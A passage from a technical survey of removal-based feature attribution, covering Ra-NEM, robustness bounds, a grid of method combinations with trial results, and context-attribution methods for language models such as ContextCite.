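If insertion and deletion curves measured the quality of an explanation, the obvious method would be to optimize them directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with Ra-NEM, a network that learns to rank the pixels of an image. At each training step, they draw a random number *k*, keep the *k* highest-ranked pixels, mask the rest, and adjust the ranking network to raise the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Because *k* is random, training covers all points on the curve without computing the whole curve at every step. Choosing the top *k* pixels is an abrupt operation with no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the scores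 and use a smooth approximation of the choice to calculate the training updates.

Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 photographs and tested on 1,000 others, with four image classifiers. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Blur replaces the missing pixels in the insertion test, and zeros replace them in the deletion test.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
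|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier relative of Ra-NEM) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16, an older convolutional network | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that its weakness is predicting the ranking in one pass, without trying out masks on the image being explained. That also makes it fast, at about 0.004 seconds per image compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE.

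The results confirm that the training works, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are better. Ra-NEM trains with blur, zeros and random noise, so the test uses two fillers it was trained on. On ConvNeXt, its score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466 depending on the filler in the test, although it beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with all three. In another reported test, masking 16.8% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but that test again uses zeros. A pixel can rank high because the classifier relies on it in ordinary photographs or because it happens to work well next to the filler, and neither test can distinguish these cases. The scores also only rank the pixels, so they can't show how much any pixel contributed.

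### Robustness as a different standard

Some researchers ask whether an explanation is stable, which they can measure without deciding which features ought to rank first. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive limits on how far the scores can move when the input or the model changes slightly. For a change of input from *x* to *x′*, and a change of model from *f* to *f′*, the limits are

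$$
\begin{aligned}
\|a(f,x) - a(f,x')\| &\le g \cdot h \cdot \|x - x'\|\\
\|a(f,x) - a(f',x)\| &\le h \cdot \max |f - f'|
\end{aligned}
$$

The removal rule determines *g*, and the summary determines *h*. For baseline and marginal removal, *g* is *L*, the maximum rate at which the model's output can change. For conditional removal, it is *L* + 2*BM*, where *B* is the largest possible absolute value of the output and *M* limits how fast the distribution of the removed features can change as the kept features change. The extra term appears because changing a kept feature also changes the likely values of the removed features.

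One of their experiments uses a logistic regression with four normally distributed features and true coefficients of 5, 0, 3 and 1, which give an *L* of about 1.5. If the first two features have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for normal distributions gives an *M* of about 1.5. The model's output is a probability and can't exceed 1, so *g* rises from about 1.5 under marginal removal to about 4.6 under conditional removal.

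Conditional removal has the advantage when the model changes. Its limit depends only on how much the two models differ on inputs that occur in the data, while the limit for the other two rules depends on differences across all possible inputs. In the extreme case where x1 and x2 always match, the earlier models 10x1 and 10x2 have the same conditional scores but opposite marginal ones.

The factor *h* is 2√*d* for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and removing one feature at a time, so these limits don't distinguish between them. It is √*d* for the mean when included, but this is partly a matter of scale, since halving all of a method's scores would halve its *h* without changing the ranking. A calculation based on the combined error over all 2^d subsets does distinguish between the summaries. With ten features, its factor is 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, 0.45 for the Shapley value and 3.3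 for removing one feature at a time. Lin and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value has the lowest possible factor among symmetric summaries whose scores stay within the range of each feature's marginal contributions. The Shapley value has the lowest if efficiency is required instead of symmetry.

The experiments agree with the theory, though the limits are often much larger than the measured changes. When two features were perfectly correlated, the limit for conditional removal was infinite, but the measured changes were moderate. Swapping the two features' coefficients left the conditional Shapley values almost unchanged but changed the baseline and marginal values considerably. In networks trained on wine quality and on three image collections, stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, made the explanations more stable. On one image collection, strong weight decay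 also made the network less accurate.

Stability alone can't identify the best method, since giving every feature a score of zero is perfectly stable. An explanation should also change when the model changes substantially. To check this, Lin and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. On the wine data, the correlation between the old and new scores fell to nearly zero for removal-based methods, but stayed around 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input even after they had randomized the whole network. This test is useful for catching a method that responds too little to the model, but it doesn't help choose between removal rules that both pass.

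### Tests with a known answer

Researchers who build the data or the model themselves know more about what an explanation should contain. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial images that let researchers remove individual parts of an object. They compare the model's outputs with and without a part, so they don't need to replace it with a gray square or a blurred patch. The designer still has to choose a summary, because removing one part at a time misses the importance of parts that can substitute for each other.

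Covert and colleagues used a different reference on census data with 12 features, which was the set of explanations they got by training a separate model for every subset of the features. Explanations from the surrogate were closest to this reference on average, although they occasionally had large errors. This is a good test of how well a method approximates conditional removal, but it can't show that conditional removal is the right goal, because the reference is itself based on conditional removal.

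Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle how much credit each feature deserves, as the dispute over x2 in the two-feature model shows. The answer is undisputed only in special cases. For example, a feature should get no credit for a prediction if the model ignores it and it is unrelated to all the other features. A method that fails such a case has a problem, but most reasonable methods pass.

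### What would count as neutral

A fully neutral test would have to obtain predictions from incomplete inputs without favoring any removal rule. This is impossible for a model that needs complete inputs, because any way of filling in the missing features is itself a removal rule that some method could use. Vision transformers can drop patches instead of filling them in, but Blücher and colleagues found that dropping patches affected a transformer's predictions in much the same way as filling them with realistic content from an image generator. A test that drops patches would therefore probably favor methods close to conditional removal.

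A more modest requirement is that a result hold under several masks. Some results of the MNIST experiment meet it. Among the methods that use the Shapley value, marginal removal did better than the uniform rule and the product of marginals in both tests under all three masks, though some of the insertion gaps were tiny. Default values and the surrogate cannot be ranked this way, because which of them does better depends on the mask.

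To make that choice, the analyst needs a test that matches the intended use, as Covert and colleagues recommend. Suppose a factory's software replaces a broken sensor's reading with that sensor's average, and an engineer wants to know which failures would change the model's predictions most. A deletion test that fills gaps with averages favors explanations that do the same, but it also reproduces what the software will do when sensors fail.

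## Which combinations are untried, and are they worth having?

The factory engineer needs a method that replaces a sensor's reading with its average, tracks one prediction and removes one sensor at a time. Covert and colleagues list the 26 existing methods in 29 rows, and none has exactly this combination. Occlusion comes closest, but it replaces removed values with zeros. The engineer can still write the method in a few lines of code. Covert and colleagues built some of the other missing combinations to see what results they would give.

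### A grid of 672 cells

The list contains 14 removal rules, 6 behaviors and 8 summaries, which make 14 × 6 × 8 = 672 possible combinations. The 29 rows cover 27 of them, or 4%. L2X and REAL-X share a combination, and so do two global methods that train separate models. SHAP covers two combinations because it has two removal rules, and KernelSHAP shares one of those combinations.

| Choice | Occupied cells per option |
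|---|---|
| Removal | Conditional 6, separate models 4, zeros 3, marginal 2, default values 2, blurring 2, the other eight 1 each |
| Behavior | Prediction 16, dataset loss 6, prediction loss 2, the other three 1 each |
| Summary | Shapley value 10, remove one 6, set that keeps the output high 5, additive model 2, the other four 1 each |

Conditional removal with the Shapley value is the most explored pairing, with methods for four of the six behaviors. SHAP, SAGE, occlusion, PredDiff and a conditional version of the permutation test can each be turned into another existing method by changing only the removal rule, only the behavior or only the summary. INVASE is the most isolated method, since no other on the list shares its removal rule or its behavior.

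672 overstates the number of distinct methods. With the right weights, the additive model reproduces the Shapley value and both one-feature rules. Surrogates, generative models, separate models and training with missing values all approximate conditional removal. Merging these leaves 10 × 6 × 5 = 300 cells. But the Banzhaf value would add 84 cells, and the grid also omits newer options such as worst-case removal and entropy. The 4% is therefore a poor guide to how much is left to discover.

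### The trial of 80 combinations

Covert and colleagues built and compared 80 combinations, 68 of them new. They used three datasets and tracked a different behavior on each.

| Data | Behavior | Removal rules | Summaries | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | One prediction | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| MNIST digits | Loss on one prediction | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Breast cancer | Dataset loss | 5 | 5 | 25 |

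The summaries were remove one, include one, the mean when included, and the Banzhaf and Shapley values. Sixteen of the 80 combinations use the Banzhaf value, so they are not in the grid of 672. None of the 80 selects features.

On the census data, an ensemble of decision trees used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In explanations of the predictions for 256 people, as before, the mean when included gave scores unlike those of the other summaries, and surrogate removal gave the scores closest to those from training a separate model for each of the 4,096 subsets of features. Default values and the uniform rule gave scores far from those of the other removal rules. Marginal removal and the product of marginals gave almost identical scores, which suggests that the features depend on each other only weakly or that the model makes little use of the dependence.

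The surrogate's advantage here was partly speed, because it needed only one prediction for each subset of features, while the averaging rules used 512 sets of replacement values.

The breast cancer task was to predict a tumor's molecular subtype from the activity of 100 genes, using data from 510 patients. Covert and colleagues used each of the 25 combinations to rank the genes by their effect on the dataset loss. For each ranking, they trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to 20, and averaged the losses. The surrogate with the Shapley value selected genes best overall, and the mean when included did about as well. Including one gene at a time did poorly, as did every combination with the uniform rule. Most combinations gave the top rank to ESR1, a gene with a documented link to breast cancer.

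This test favors conditional removal, because a new model benefits from any gene that carries information about the tumor, whether or not the original model used it. The sample of genes was also favorable, because Covert and colleagues drew ten random sets of 100 from 17,814 and kept the set that gave the best predictions. With only 510 patients, small differences between combinations may be due to chance.

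The combination that did best on the cancer data was also close to an existing method. It paired the surrogate with the Shapley value, which Covert and colleagues describe as roughly SAGE. The same pair gave the clearest heatmaps on the digits, where they describe it as roughly LossSHAP. The trial's 68 new combinations therefore produced no clear improvement on the best existing methods. They were still useful, because comparing them showed which of a method's choices made it work.

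### Are the choices independent?

The definitions allow any combination of the three choices, but how well one choice works can depend on the others.

Suppose ten pixels always have the same value, 1 in half the images and 0 in the rest, and a model adds them up. For an image where all ten are 1, the output is 10, and the average output is 5. Marginal removal fills the hidden pixels with 0.5 on average, so each pixel adds 0.5 whenever it is revealed. Under conditional removal, the first pixel we reveal determines the others and raises the prediction from 5 to 10 at once, and the remaining nine add nothing. Each pixel then gets these scores:

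| Removal | Remove one | Include one | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

With marginal removal, the choice of summary makes no difference. With conditional removal, it decides whether the pixels look essential or irrelevant.

Something similar happened on the MNIST digits. Hiding one pixel with the surrogate barely changed the loss, because the surrounding pixels predicted its value, so the heatmap was mostly noise. Including one pixel at a time gave a heatmap much like the Shapley value's. In the deletion test that masks pixels with the surrogate, switching the explanation from marginal to surrogate removal lowered the score for removing one pixel from 0.875 to 0.426 but raised the score for including one from 0.189 to 1.059. An analyst therefore has to choose the removal rule and the summary together.

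Combining conditional removal with removing one feature at a time is a poor choice for many purposes, even though two established methods, PredDiff and the conditional permutation test, do it. It works well for testing whether a feature carries information that no other feature supplies. A hospital might use it when deciding whether to drop an expensive blood test.

The trial can't show how behavior interacts with the other two choices, because each behavior was tested on a different dataset and model. Including one feature at a time worked well on the digits and badly on the cancer data, but the cause could be the behavior, the data or the model.

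### Why a cell is empty

Some combinations require too much computation. Training a separate model for every subset of features was possible with 12 census features, but 100 genes would require about 10^30 models. Removing one gene at a time would require only 101 models, which is why methods that retrain models often use this summary.

Other combinations can be computed but mean very little. Three removal rules work only on images and two behaviors cover a whole dataset, which with the eight summaries gives 48 combinations, all untried. Each would measure the importance of a fixed position in the frame, which may show sky in one photograph and a roof in the next. That could be informative for aligned medical scans, but not for ordinary photographs.

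A third group of combinations was already in use when the list appeared. One is ordinary feature selection, which few people regard as a way of explaining models. Baseline removal with the Shapley value has no row, although Sundararajan and Najmi analyzed it in 2019. Surrogate removal with the Shapley value has no row either, although Covert and colleagues mention that other researchers proposed it in 2020.

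The number of untried combinations also depends on how finely one divides the options. Herbinger and colleagues use options that make only 27 combinations, and the similar grid by Fumagalli and colleagues has no empty cells.

### Faster Shapley values and a new kind of feature

Surrogate removal with the Shapley value has since become a practical tool. FastSHAP, a network that outputs Shapley values directly, appeared while the journal paper was under review. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, give its training objective as

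$$\text{minimize the average of } \Big(u(S) - u(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} a_i(x)\Big)^2$$

over inputs and over subsets drawn with suitable weights. The scores of the kept features should add up to what is gained by knowing them. For a single input, this is essentially the regression behind KernelSHAP, so the network can learn Shapley values without ever seeing a correct one. A surrogate suits this training well because it supplies each *u*(S) in one run.

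Stiller and colleagues extend the idea to neural operators, which turn one function into another. For example, a neural operator might predict how heat will spread across a plate from the current temperature at every point. The operator accepts measurements on any grid. If each grid point is a feature, a finer grid has more features, and the attribution scores change even though the plate and the model are the same.

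Their solution is the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to infinitely many players. It gives every point a density, and a region's score is the integral of that density over the region. One explainer produced scores for a heat problem on grids of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 points without retraining, and both sets of scores were close to those of a standard estimator.

OperatorSHAP replaces hidden regions with a baseline, tracks the prediction at one point and uses a form of the Shapley value, so its combination of the three choices is not new. It does define a feature in a new way, as does much of the later work.

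### Passages in a prompt as features

Language models often answer from documents that a user or a search tool has put in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence of those documents as a feature. It deletes random groups of sentences, records the log-odds that the language model would still generate its original response, and fits a linear model to the results. Each sentence's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

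ContextCite is close to LIME, but it deletes sentences outright, without filler, and samples every subset of sentences with equal probability. Its scores would therefore be Banzhaf values if it didn't add a penalty that sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty saves computation when only a few sentences matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the fit needed 32 random deletions for a context of 98 sentences, fewer than the 98 needed to delete each sentence once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and found that the linear fit was often accurate.

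*AttriBoT* (2024), which efficiently approximates remove-one scores, describes ContextCite as approximating them too. But ContextCite's scores can differ from remove-one scores when passages overlap. If two sentences state the same fact, each has a remove-one score of 0 but a positive Banzhaf value, as with the two smoke detectors.

Later methods change one choice at a time:

- **Summary.** *SPEX* (2025) scores interactions among passages. In a text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits boosted trees instead of a linear model. Its lead over the sparse linear fit grew with the number of random masks, up to a budget that would come to 7,168 for 128 sentences. With a few dozen runs, the linear fit may still be the sensible choice.
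- **Removal.** *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations with AI agents. It blocks the model's attention to a passage instead of deleting the text, so the rest of the conversation keeps its position.
- **Feature size.** *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for whole documents, which is feasible only for a small number of them. One step assumes that the documents are independent, although documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

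*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for remove-one scores on long prompts. The method lets each token (a word or part of a word) fade out gradually and expands the model's output as a Taylor series in the amount of fading. The gradient gives the first-order effect of every token at once, and derivatives along random directions estimate the higher-order effects. The method runs the model directly for the few tokens where these estimates would be least reliable.

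If the higher-order effects shrink fast enough, the number of model calls needed for an error of about ε grows like √log(1/ε)/ε, regardless of prompt length. For ε = 0.01, this formula gives about 215 calls, while removing each token of a 10,000-token prompt in turn takes 10,000. The formula omits a constant factor, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also computes derivatives. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their experiments used a model with only about a billion parameters, so how well the assumption holds for much larger models is uncertain.

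A passage can also be redundant with what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, show that such a passage may score near zero even if it contains the answer. They fine-tuned models on part of the relevant material and compared how passages ranked before and after. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the four methods they tested, including ContextCite and AttriBoT.

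Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend them. If a model answers from its own knowledge, ContextCite should not credit the context. A low score correctly indicates that the response would be the same without the passage. The passage may still support the answer, so a reader who wants sources to check needs a different method.

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities that these methods track, so an analyst may explain an open model instead and assume the results carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this assumption on yes/no questions about short texts. Pairs of models agreed less on which sentences mattered than on the answers. Median agreement on what mattered was 0.451 for removing sentences and 0.168 for removing single words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*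 (2026) first trains a surrogate for the closed model and then uses it to train an explainer, in the same order as REAL-X. A surrogate trained for a particular model should be more likely to match it than an unrelated open model.

### Training data and model components

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that researchers have used linear fits like ContextCite's to score input features, training examples and the internal parts of a model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose treating all three as versions of one problem. The separate fields have developed many of the same methods under different names:

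| What is scored | One at a time | Shapley value | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | Occlusion | SHAP | LIME |
| Training examples | Leave-one-out | Data Shapley | Datamodels |
| Model components | Causal tracing | Neuron Shapley | COAR |

Leave-one-out retrains the model without one training example and measures the change. Causal tracing runs a network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with a single component restored to its clean value. In feature attribution terms, causal tracing includes one component at a time and uses the corrupted run as the baseline.

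The three problems differ most in removal. Retraining without an example requires no replacement value, so the dispute between marginal and conditional removal doesn't arise. But every value of *u* requires a training run, so even leave-one-out needs 1,001 runs for a thousand examples. Removing components takes less compute, but the analyst has to choose a replacement, as with features, such as zero or the value from another input. Redundancy is a problem in all three cases. If two training examples are duplicates, leaving out either one may change nothing.

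Zhang and colleagues' own table of methods has three empty cells, and they recommend filling them:

- game-theoretic values other than the Shapley value, for components
- second-order gradients, for components
- learned masks, for training data

The position paper by Zhang and colleagues doesn't test whether the untried combinations would be useful. One of the gaps may exist partly because similar work goes by another name. A learned mask for training data would pick out a small set of examples that preserves the model's performance. Research on coresets, which the paper mentions separately as an approach to data selection, has much the same goal.

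### Some combinations missing from both lists

The four combinations below are called untried only because they appear neither in the 29 rows of the 2021 list nor among the 80 combinations of the trial. They may still appear in earlier work that the list missed or in papers published since 2021.

One untried combination is **conditional removal, the loss against the model's own output for one input, and the Shapley value**. Its scores would show which features bring a prediction close to its final value, and they need no label. Shapley Effects scores are the averages of these local scores over a dataset, so computing Shapley Effects input by input would also give the local scores with almost no extra computation.

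**Surrogate removal, one prediction, and the smallest set whose removal destroys the output** Meaningful Perturbations is the only method on the list that looks for the smallest such set, and it removes features by blurring the image. With the ten identical pixels, conditional removal would make the method select all ten if the penalty per pixel is below 0.5, because any pixel left visible reveals the rest. This could help users who want an explanation to name more than one member of a correlated group. The surrogate would have to predict well from very few features, so its training must include such small subsets.

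Surrogate removal could be combined with the dataset loss against the model's output and a summary that selects the best set of a fixed size. This would find the columns that best reproduce a model's decisions across all cases. A company could use it to decide which data to stop collecting with little change to its decisions. This is ordinary feature selection with the model's output in place of the label, so someone may well have done it under that name.

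Combining marginal removal, the loss on one labeled prediction, and a set chosen with a penalty per feature would find features that lead to the correct answer by themselves, but it can fail to explain an error. In the two-feature model at (1,1), the model predicts 12 and the true label is 6. The average prediction of 5.8 is already nearly correct, so any penalty above 0.04 per feature makes the empty set the best choice, which doesn't show why the model predicted 12.
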